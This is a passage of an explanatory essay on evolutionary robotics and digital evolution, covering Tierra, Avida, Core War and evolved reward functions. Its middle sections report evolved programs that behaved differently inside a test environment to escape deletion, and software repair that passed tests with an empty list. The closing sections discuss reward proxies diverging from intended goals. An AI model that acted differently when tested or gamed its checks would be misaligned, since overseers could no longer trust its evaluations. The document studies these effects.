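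Each robot can detect its own position but can't sense any other robot. It continuously emits a single number and receives the number its nearest neighbour emits, which doesn't indicate the neighbour's distance or direction. Its genome is a set of equations that determine how it moves and what it emits, and mutations can add terms or whole equations.

In the run that Grouchy and colleagues describe, robots at first ignored the numbers they received and met only by chance. After about five million time steps, they began to emit numbers that corresponded closely to how far north they were, and births increased. Much later, births increased again, and the number a robot emitted now depended on both of its coordinates and on the number it was receiving, so it no longer corresponded to any one position.

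With this system, two robots could find each other in two stages. First, the robot emitting the larger number, which was further north, moved south while the other moved north. When they were level, both numbers began to rise, faster for the robot further west. The larger number now meant "west", and the robots closed the remaining gap. A single number was ambiguous, so the robots needed the exchange to respond correctly.

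The simpler kind of signalling evolved in 99 of 100 runs, and nine of those populations went on to evolve the two-stage kind. Grouchy and colleagues call two-stage signalling symbolic because the meaning of a signal depends on other signals. That stretches the word to cover a few inherited equations, although they describe the system as rudimentary and point out that people mostly learn their symbols. They also suggest, but didn't test, that eavesdropping may have favoured two-stage signalling, because a third robot that hears only half the exchange can't work out where the others are.

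Two robots in NoiseWorld both gain from meeting, so neither benefits from misleading the other. The unrelated robots in Lausanne competed for places at the food and evolved to keep their lights off there. This conflict of interest probably explains the difference in honesty, and there is no reason to think that removing the score makes robots more honest.

### Populations that can grow or die out

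The number of robots in the mEDEA experiments stayed the same, and in NoiseWorld every birth caused a death, so neither population could grow. Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) removed this limit in a simulation described in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating*. They started with 30 four-legged robots in a world 25 metres square. In some experiments, the robots could reproduce only inside circular mating zones, and each zone moved after robots mated in it.

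When the robots' deaths depended on age and chance, none of 192 runs lasted the planned 100 generations. The population died out in 182 and exceeded the upper limit in ten, all of which had 20 zones, the most tested. In other runs, each robot started with 100 units of energy, lost five per generation and died when it had none left. When mating used 25 units, populations tended to die out with fewer than about 15 zones and to explode with more. A rule that made death more likely in crowded places kept 97% of runs going, but the robots' walking got worse over the generations.

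Peterson and colleagues conclude that only selection by fitness kept the population stable, but their fitness rule guaranteed stability by keeping a fixed number of the best walkers in every generation. Keeping the same number of robots at random would also have held the population steady, though it wouldn't have favoured good walking. The experiment does show how hard it is to balance births and deaths when nothing fixes the population's size.

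### Adding a task

The behaviour that best does the job people want from their robots may not be the one that spreads genomes most. Suppose a swarm has to collect litter from the far corners of a hall. A robot that searches the corners collects ten pieces in its lifetime and passes its genome to three others, while one that stays in the crowded middle collects one piece and passes its genome to six. If the robots pick genomes at random from those they receive, the number that stay in the middle doubles every generation relative to those that search the corners, and the swarm collects less litter.

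The designers can correct this by making each robot send its litter count with its genome and making the receivers pick genomes in proportion to those counts. Each collector's genome then has a weight of 3 × 10 = 30, against 6 × 1 = 6 for the others, so the collectors gain fivefold on the others in each generation. But because the two factors multiply, a robot that collects 100 pieces in a corner where it meets nobody still has a weight of zero.

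Researchers have tried to combine the two pressures in several ways. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes MONEE, an extension of mEDEA that rewards task performance and uses a "market" to balance several tasks. According to the 2018 review by Bredeche and colleagues, the market stopped swarms from concentrating on one task but didn't lead individual robots to specialise. *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, a thesis on mEDEA, reports that adding a measure of relative fitness helped simulated swarms maintain their energy for longer. So selection without a score had not fully developed even a skill that helps genomes to spread.

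A swarm may do badly even if every robot maximises its own score. Robots looking for food might all go to the richest patch because each expects to collect most there, although the swarm would collect more if some went elsewhere. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between a Nash equilibrium, in which no robot can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the social optimum, which is best for the task. The paper warns that the slightest misalignment between the robots' interests and the swarm's can lead the swarm to settle on worse behaviour than it could achieve.

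To score each robot exactly by what it contributes to the group, designers would generally need to know how well every possible subset of the swarm would perform. Twenty robots have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) subsets, and each extra robot doubles the number. Designers can't run a real swarm through the same hour a million times, so they have to approximate. Giving every robot the same genome removes the conflict between robots, but then a central computer has to choose that genome, which embodied evolution was meant to avoid.

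Cazenille and colleagues see two partial remedies. Robots can interact mostly with close relatives, which favours helping, as Hamilton's rule predicts. They can also pool what they observe, which gives each a better estimate of how the group is doing. But if the signals evolve too, robots may evolve to communicate badly to gain an advantage over competitors. Full alignment is therefore realistic mainly where a robot's own score is already a good measure of its contribution, such as when each robot clears litter from a separate room.

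In their review, Bredeche and colleagues acknowledge that robots adapting by themselves may develop in ways their users don't want. They add that close supervision may be impossible in the situations where such robots would be most useful. They suggest one approach in which users guide evolution with feedback, and the robots use that feedback to build a model of what the users want.

### Evolution on board real robots

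Evolution is slow on real robots because each genome has to control a machine for a while before its effects are visible. In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) note that producing capable robots had previously taken days or weeks. In their experiments, each test took 30 seconds, which allowed 120 tests in a one-hour run. At that rate, a single robot would need nearly six months to test the 500,000 genomes in one Lausanne population's evolution.

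An hour was enough for simple tasks. One robot evolved to drive without hitting obstacles, and another to find a target area five centimetres in radius. Three robots evolved to gather in one of two zones. When the researchers simulated motor faults in several robots at once, the robots adapted and could do the task again. These experiments show that evolution can run on board robots, but people wrote a fitness function for each task.

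Faster computers on the robots have shortened the process. Robohub's *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go* (2019) describes a swarm in Bristol that ran the entire search on its own processors and performed well within 15 minutes. The controllers were readable, so engineers could check them before using them elsewhere. Here too, the team was looking for behaviour it wanted. It said the next step was to take the swarm out of the laboratory.

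The behaviour that has evolved on board real robots is modest, but the experiments have been very short. Twenty robots with 70-second lifetimes go through fewer than 40 generations in 45 minutes, and test fewer than 800 genomes in total. Simulations have fewer of these limits, but they have not produced much more. In their 2018 review, Bredeche and colleagues found simple cooperation and some division of labour, but considered the tasks too simple to be of much practical interest. Populations in which different robots inherit different roles had evolved only under very specific conditions, and no experiment had achieved evolution that keeps producing more complex behaviour.

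## What happens when programs copy themselves and compete inside a computer?

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the routine that copied a robot's genome, and mutation could not alter that routine. A self-copying program contains its copying routine in its own code, so mutation can change how it copies. In a simulated world called Tierra, one such mutation produced programs that had lost their copying routine and spread by running their neighbours'.

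### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) treated a computer's memory as space and its processor time as energy. His system, Tierra, had a memory that held 60,000 instructions. Each program occupied a block of it and had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns to run. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made many errors were removed sooner. The system flipped about one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, and occasionally flipped bits elsewhere in memory. Nobody scored the programs, and a program became common if it left many copies before the reaper removed it.

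Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that are hard to remove because their code keeps changing, whereas Tierra's programs are only data to the computer that runs the simulation. Almost any random change also breaks a program written in real machine code, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions. In most machine languages, a program jumps to a numbered address. In Tierra, it specifies a short pattern, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match.

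He started each run with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. Its copying routine then copied the program into the new block one instruction at a time. Finally, it gave the copy a processor of its own and started again. After some 400,000 instructions, about 375 copies filled the memory.

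The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. One arose when a single flipped bit turned the pattern that marked the copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. When its offspring called the routine, the system found no match in the offspring's own code and searched the neighbouring code. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but allowed them to run one another's code. The parasite's processor could therefore run a neighbour's copying routine while still holding the parasite's own address and length, producing another parasite. This did not harm the host directly, but the host had to compete with a program that had little more than half as much to copy.

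More programs evolved in response:

| Length in instructions | Ray's name for it | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Immune host | Copied itself and resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite | Could live off the immune host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Took over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Copied itself only beside similar programs |
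| 27 | Cheater | Took over processors passing between social programs |

Ray tested several of these relationships by putting the programs together in a fresh memory. The 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor coexisted indefinitely. Their numbers rose and fell in turn, because parasites that became too common ran out of hosts. The same parasite soon died out when placed with the immune host.

The hyper-parasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control passed to the hyper-parasite's own code instead of returning to the parasite. That code stored the hyper-parasite's address and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on made hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved. A social program jumped to a pattern at the end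 of the similar program before it in memory, and ran on from there into its own beginning. Ray thinks selection favoured this because it allowed programs to be shorter. The neighbour apparently lost nothing, so this was not the self-sacrificing help that Hamilton's rule explains.

Ray decided how processor time depended on a program's length, but he did not choose which programs to copy. The small parasites proliferated when his settings favoured short programs. The shortest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication.

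Parasites also helped keep the population varied. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together and turned off mutation, and only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

### Avida and the organisms that failed a test

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written ancestor that copies itself, but people can reward programs with extra processor time for chosen computations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each program occupies a place on a grid and has its own private memory, which rules out the trick Tierra's parasites used. Suppose a program needs 800 steps to copy itself, and a calculation adds 100 steps but doubles the program's processor time. While an ordinary program makes nine copies, the one that calculates makes 16. Avida therefore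 combines the breeder setting with the open one, since people decide what to reward but the programs do the copying.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with programs of this kind. Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations when they could not also evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise.

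Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. Selection for speed had continued in the main population, where faster copiers still spread. The test removed mutants that copied quickly both inside and outside it, but left those that copied quickly only outside it. This difference could evolve without any program representing that it was in a test, because responding to particular inputs was enough.

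Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but copying rates still went up. Programs now performed the rewarded computations only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing, and if it passed, it copied itself faster than its parent from then on. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the population ran and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

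Two other cases in the collection show specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated measure in a way its author did not want. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

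The other case comes from a 1997 tournament for students, in which programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, played moves extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the new move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. The network received only the board as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. Crashing them was an evolved effect of its behaviour, but there is no evidence that the network pursued this as a goal.

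Lehman and colleagues chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often evolution exploits a faulty score. But they think such exploits are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Agents that learn by trial and error, without evolving, also exploit faulty scores.

### Copying without an ancestor

Tierra and Avida each began with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether such programs could arise from random code. Its main simulation contained a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. The strings were programs in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the system paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end,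 ran the result for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners as they ran, so a program that wrote its own code over its partner would leave two copies of itself.

The researchers detected these replicators mainly by their effect on the soup. They calculated the entropy of the individual bytes, which measures how unpredictable each byte is. They then compressed the whole soup with a text compressor and subtracted the compressed size, in bits per original byte, from the entropy. In a soup of random bytes, both figures are about 8 bits, so the difference is near zero. If copies of a single program fill the soup and its bytes have an entropy of 4 bits, the soup compresses to almost nothing and the difference approaches 4.

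They also gave every byte a label that was копied with it when a program copied the byte. A soup started with about eight million different labels and normally settled at about three million. When a replicator took over, the number collapsed, and the researchers could trace the surviving labels back to the string where the replicator first appeared. In the run they examined most closely, this happened at about round 2,355.

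Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely present at the start, since only three of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. With no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half the runs still ended in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

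A follow-up that shares two authors with the original study has weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a detector that tests individual programs. It runs a program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five steps. It repeats this chain several times to see whether the results agree. In the ordinary soup, the first replicator appeared after about five million such tests, on average. Generating strings at random took about 29 million tests, but only about 450,000 when the researchers made half of the random bytes instructions. Replicators therefore appeared sooner through interaction than in uniformly random strings, but later than in random strings where half the bytes were instructions.

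Programs still have to interact for a replicator to spread, because mutating each program separately gives it no way to copy itself into others. Replicators took over in 40% of runs in the earlier experiment, and some of the other runs may have contained replicators that died out. A single hand-written replicator placed in a random soup took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

Whether self-copying programs emerge also depends on the programming language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found such programs by random search in Lisp. In one version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators take over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they saw none emerge after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could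 write was 60 bytes long. None emerged in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either, although hand-written replicators often took over the soup in both versions.

### Evolving fighters with a language model

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and try to make one another crash. Some scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them, some copy themselves around the memory, and some search for opponents before attacking. Most random changes to a warrior ruin it, so Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes. The model did not copy itself.

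In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior against the winners of all previous rounds. Warriors that were still running shared points at every step, so a warrior gained by surviving and by eliminating others. To keep the search varied, the algorithm sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one of each kind.

Warriors that the model wrote without any evolution beat an average of 1.7% of human-written warriors. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each specialist alone beat or drew with only 27.9% on average. Evolving warriors over several rounds made them more general, and one beat about 80% of human-written warriors.

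Facing old opponents as well as new ones also reduced cycling, as it had for the predators and prey in Lausanne. Extending the history from one round to ten cut the number of sets of three warriors in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first by 77%. But Core War is further from natural selection than Tierra, because here an algorithm chose which warriors to keep, using a score that people had written.

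### Why these worlds stop producing new complexity

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions and favoured neither short nor long programs. Most programs stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long for at least 178 million executed instructions. Within another million or two, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. The most common lengths kept changing after that, but populations never settled at substantially greater lengths. These runs do not show complexity rising without limit, although Ray had called Tierra's evolution open-ended, meaning that it could keep producing structures nobody had designed.

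Whether a world has stalled depends on what researchers measure. One Tierra run of 526 million instructions produced programs of 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180, so new kinds were still appearing. But a program of a new length may not have a new ability. The compression measure in *Computational Life* is good at detecting when replicators take over, but a soup filled with copies of one short program can also score well on it. The researchers saw competing replicators keep changing after a takeover, although in one Forth simulation they remained broadly similar.

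In the Core War experiment, Kumar and colleagues measured code and behaviour separately. Across 96 runs, the warriors' code remained as varied as before, while their results against human-written opponents became more alike from run to run and changed less from round to round. New code therefore kept appearing after behaviour had begun to change more slowly. The trend in behaviour was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. They also expected some slowing within each run, because each new warrior joins a longer list of opponents and so changes the task less. For example, a new warrior would be one of two opponents in the second round but one of 20 in the twentieth.

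Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, blame scores written by the experimenter for evolution levelling off. A score can select only for what its author specified, so continuing novelty has to come from interactions among the organisms. In one simulation they describe, some individuals evolved to stay at a single food source and others to travel between two, although nobody had specified either behaviour. The travellers survived only because the others kept the food sources productive between their visits. This explanation fits systems with a fixed task but cannot explain Tierra, which had no score and still levelled off.

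Improvements may also become harder to find. Channon and Damper cite Kauffman and Levin's result that, when a mutant's success is unrelated to its parent's, each improvement halves the number of better variants within reach, so the next one takes twice as long. If the first takes ten generations, the 21st takes more than ten million. Small mutations usually preserve much of what already works, which eases the problem, so Channon and Damper recommend small changes and genomes that lengthen slowly.

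Longer genomes contain more copying errors. At Tierra's usual error rates, a program of 80 instructions makes one error in every 12 to 31 copies, while a program of 1,000 makes one in every one to three. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their most common program length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and he suspects their programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. Copying errors may also have helped to keep programs in the other populations from growing longer. One could test this by lowering the error rate as programs lengthen and seeing whether they grow past the previous limit. The limit on length is not the only obstacle to complexity, however, since one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions when Ray's settings favoured long programs.

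Tierra's programs may also have run out of things to adapt to. The only resources in the simulated computer were memory and processor time, and much of what evolved was a response to other programs. Once hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites, there was no more selection for new defences against parasites. Channon and Damper tried to keep organisms adapting to one another in a world of simple organisms with neural networks and no explicit fitness score. One species evolved to overcome a difficulty created by another's collective behaviour, but the results fell short of the increasingly complex behaviour they wanted.

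## Has evolution ever given a machine new goals?

Evolution can change what a machine seeks if the machine's genome includes its reward function. Most of the robots and programs described so far had no reward function. The robots that gathered at the sun inherited a goal directly, in the connections that steered them. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have built agents that inherit a sense of which situations are good and then learn to reach them. Some of these agents evolved rewards that nobody had chosen for them. But the researchers decided what the agents could find rewarding, and in most experiments they also wrote the fitness function.

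### Inherited judgements

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated world contained plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls, and carnivores that hunted the agents. Nobody scored the agents, which died when their energy or health ran out and reproduced when they had gathered enough energy.

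Each genome specified two neural networks. The evaluation network used what the agent sensed to rate its situation as a single number, and the action network chose the agent's moves. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, while the action network began with inherited connection strengths and changed through learning. After every move, the agent compared its new rating with the previous one. Learning made that move more likely in similar situations if the rating had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. The evaluation network therefore acted as a reward function, and Ackley and Littman wrote of "inherited goals".

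The original paper left out many of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and published the code. In their version, an agent can see four squares in each direction. The signal from a plant rises from 0.5 at four squares away to 1 when the plant is next to the agent. If the evaluation network gives a positive weight to the signal for a plant to the north, each step towards the plant raises the evaluation, and the agent learns to approach. A mutation can make this one inherited number negative, in which case the same steps lower the evaluation and the agent learns to keep away.

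Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one, but they reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any population that was still alive after 2,000 steps. They also tried a second type of controller, a short list of "if–then" rules that an agent can adjust by learning. The table shows the average number of steps the populations survived.

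| What the population had | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining evolution with learning worked best with both controllers, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Agents that moved at random survived for 864 steps, slightly longer than those with neural networks that evolved without learning. The time limit may be partly responsible. An agent with full energy can walk for 333 steps without eating, so 2,000 steps may have allowed too few generations for evolution to improve the agents much.

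These results don't show that inheriting a good evaluation network is what helped. Agents in the combined populations also inherited the starting strengths of their action networks, which could have given them useful habits from birth. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting agents inherit only the evaluation network and giving every action network random starting strengths.

### How judgements drift

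Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They attributed both its success and its extinction partly to the Baldwin effect and what they called "shielding".

The Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, is the tendency of learned skills to become inborn. Downing's *Heterochronous Neural Baldwinism* describes two phases. In the first, individuals that can learn do better than those that rely on inborn skills alone. In the second, mutations make some of the learned skills inborn, and selection favours these mutations if having to learn the skills is a disadvantage and the environment stays much the same from one generation to the next.

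In the rebuilt world, for example, an agent needs 60 units of energy to reproduce, and a newborn that wanders for 50 steps before it learns to approach plants uses 15. A mutant that heads for plants from birth saves most of those 15 units, so it can reproduce sooner.

Once agents are born with a tendency to approach plants, they have less need of an evaluation network that favours plants. Before, a mutation that reversed this judgement would have taught an agent to avoid its food, and the agent would probably have starved. Now an agent with the same mutation still starts out approaching plants, and it may reproduce before learning has done much to undo that habit, so the inborn habit shields the mutation from selection.

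Mutations can then accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of reversing the judgement and selection no longer opposes the change. The share of family lines that have kept the original judgement throughout is 0.99ⁿ after n generations, which falls below half after 69 generations and to about 5% after 300. Agents with the reversed judgement would still walk towards plants, so an observer might not notice the change. But if their inborn habit later failed, perhaps because the plants looked different, these agents would learn to avoid food.

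Drift can therefore give machines new rewards that nobody designed and selection never favoured. The evidence that this contributed to an extinction comes from a single population, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Judgements that are useful but wrong

In Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that this made evaluation fairly simple, because those two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced. An agent that valued high energy was already close to valuing what selection favoured.

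Batali and Grundy removed this help. In one of their worlds, a situation is a string of four binary digits, and an agent can flip one digit at a time. Strings with two 1s add a point to the agent's fitness, strings with three or four 1s subtract one, and the rest have no effect. The agent sees the digits but gets no signal about which strings are good. To learn useful behaviour, it has to inherit a network that can evaluate them.

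In some of the simulations, agents evolved judgements accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. Whether they did depended strongly on the world and on how their networks were connected. The judgements that evolved tended to be systematically wrong, and these errors often improved the agents' behaviour. According to Batali and Grundy, the errors made important features of the world easier to learn and encoded useful strategies. A reward function that measures fitness accurately therefore does not always lead to the highest fitness.

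### Where rewards come from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a definition. They started with a learning agent, a set R of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F. An agent with reward function r lives out its life in one of these environments, which produces a history h of everything that happens to it. The best reward function is

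r* = arg max E[F(h)], with r chosen from R.

E is the average over the environments, and "arg max" means the r for which that average is highest. In practice, one gives a newborn agent a reward function, puts it in a random environment, lets it learn for a lifetime, and adds up its fitness. One repeats this in many environments, averages the results, and moves on to the next reward function.

Singh and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout an agent's lifetime, but their positions differed from one lifetime to the next. Eating ended an agent's hunger for one step, which added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step, so an agent had to keep going back for water to eat often.

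The reward function could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 combinations of values, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This function rewards a hungry agent for relieving its thirst, although the fitness function doesn't include thirst. When a hungry, thirsty agent drinks, its reward immediately improves by 0.04 per step. Thirst takes ten steps to return on average, so one drink adds about 0.4 in total, compared with 0.51 when an agent that isn't thirsty eats. The agent can therefore learn to value water before it learns that drinking lets it eat.

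An agent rewarded only for eating is slow to learn that drinking helps it eat. Drinking brings no reward until the agent has crossed the rooms to the food and eaten, and it must make many such trips before it learns to connect the meal with the drink. With unlimited time it would learn this, because its learning method eventually finds the behaviour that brings the most reward. But lifetimes were limited, and the agents rewarded only for satisfying hunger ate less often.

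The thirst penalty also has to be small. The agents valued each future step at 99% of the one before, so a constant reward on every step adds up to 100 times that reward. Under the best reward function, an agent that stayed by the water and drank forever would receive a total of about −1. That is better than the −5 for staying hungry and thirsty, but the agent still has a reason to leave and find food. If being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.5 per step, staying by the water would be worth 50, and the agent would have little reason to eat. Singh and colleagues found reward functions under which agents spent far more time not thirsty, but those agents ate too rarely to do well.

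In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward function still raised a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step when it opened a box. Agents with this function learned to open boxes while they were empty, and began eating regularly as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone had to start learning about the boxes when the food appeared.

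This is good evidence of a change in what the agents pursued. Two agents with the same learning method in the same world behaved differently because their reward functions differed, and one repeatedly opened boxes that could not yet improve its fitness. Singh and colleagues compare this behaviour to play and curiosity in animals.

They found these reward functions by dividing the range of possible values into steps and searching through the combinations, not by evolving them. The experiments show which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not how readily mutation would produce them. Other researchers had already evolved reward functions, including on real robots.

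### Robots that evolved rewards

In Japan, Kenji Doya and his colleagues built a small two-wheeled robot called the Cyber Rodent to study how rewards could arise from animals' needs to survive and reproduce. It had a camera, recharged itself by capturing battery packs, and could "mate" by exchanging genomes with another robot over an infrared link.

In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) gave robots fixed rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, and let a second set of rewards evolve. In experiments on real robots, rewards evolved for seeing battery packs and other robots. These rewards encouraged a robot to approach a battery before it had captured one, much as the thirst penalty encouraged agents to drink before they had eaten.

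The evolved rewards were subordinate to fixed rewards chosen by people. People decided that batteries were worth having, and the robots evolved a reward for seeing them. Singh and colleagues note that Uchibe and Doya's method relied on special learning algorithms which guaranteed that, in the long run, the robots would behave as the fixed rewards required. The evolved rewards could therefore change how a robot learned but were not supposed to change its final behaviour.

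Stefan Elfwing, working with Uchibe, Doya and others, later relied less on comparing scores. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2011), each robot ran a small population of virtual agents, one at a time. The agents' reward functions evolved along with the settings that controlled their learning. Agents reproduced only by mating, were more likely to leave offspring if they had more energy when they mated, and did not exchange information about their fitness. The researchers evolved the agents in simulation and then tested the results on two real robots, so the evolution did not take place in a free-living robot population.

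Rewards that help an agent survive can also stop it reproducing. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that chose when to mate. The agents received rewards for gaining energy but not for mating, so they learned to mate less often, and learning worked against evolution. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

The researchers had to add the reward for mating by hand because the agents could not inherit a different reward function. If they could have, a mutant that found mating rewarding would probably have left more offspring than the others, and the new reward could have spread by itself. The agents would then have had a goal that nobody gave them, although the researchers would have created the conditions that favoured that goal.

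### The proxy argument

These experiments illustrate a general argument about evolved goals. Selection favours agents that leave copies of themselves, but an agent can't learn from the number of copies it will eventually leave, so it has to learn from things it can sense during its life. Reward functions spread if they reward things that led to copies in the environments of the agent's ancestors. These things are called proxies because they stand in for reproductive success. When the environment changes, an agent may keep seeking a proxy that no longer leads to reproduction.

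People's taste for sugar is the usual example. When sweet foods were mostly ripe fruit and honey, liking them helped people get enough energy. In a supermarket, the same taste can damage their health, and an artificial sweetener can satisfy it while supplying almost no energy.

A robot could have the same problem. Suppose its ancestors lived in a hall where nine out of ten green lights marked a battery. A battery supplies 10 units of energy and driving to a light uses 2, so approaching a green light gains 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 units on average. A reward for seeing green lights would be useful and could spread. If someone moves the robot to a building where nine out of ten green lights are exit signs, the average gain per trip becomes 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 unit. The robot still finds green lights well, but it runs out of energy by driving to them.

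The best reward function in the hungry–thirsty world may contain another proxy that would fail in a different world. It gives 1.0 to an agent that is fed and thirsty, but only 0.5 to one that is fed and not thirsty. Thirsty agents couldn't eat, so they were seldom fed and thirsty at once. The higher reward therefore did no harm, and selection couldn't correct it. In a world where thirsty agents could eat, the same function would encourage them to stay thirsty.

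How far a reward departs from fitness also depends on the agent. The thirst penalty helped because learning was slow and life was short. An agent that could work out immediately why it needed water would gain little from a separate reward for drinking. Better learners may need fewer proxies for outcomes they can observe. Better learning wouldn't help with outcomes that come after their deaths, such as how many grandchildren they have.

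Some writers on AI use human evolution to argue that a system trained for one purpose will end up pursuing another. The Alignment Forum post *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* describes this argument in order to dispute it. According to the argument, evolution optimised people for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well their genes spread, including through their relatives), but people don't explicitly pursue it. They use contraception, for example. So we shouldn't expect an AI that people optimise for human values to pursue those values explicitly either.

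The post replies that the first premise is only shorthand. Evolution selects traits that helped their bearers survive and reproduce, but it has no goal of producing creatures that want to maximise the spread of their genes. The post also considers the second premise misleading, and concludes that human evolution may even be weak evidence that an AI would keep pursuing human values as it becomes more capable.

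*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also argues that human drives have stayed close to reproductive success. It cites the nobility's concern with bloodlines and legacies, and suggests that at least some people have consciously tried to have many descendants. It adds that if other drives failed too often, genes that led people to consciously try would become more common.

That last point is correct, but the correction works through selection, which takes generations and doesn't change the goals of existing individuals. If most of a robot population seeks green lights and moves to the building with exit signs, the few robots that respond to the batteries themselves may eventually take over. Until then, the others keep driving to the exits, and the whole population may die out first.

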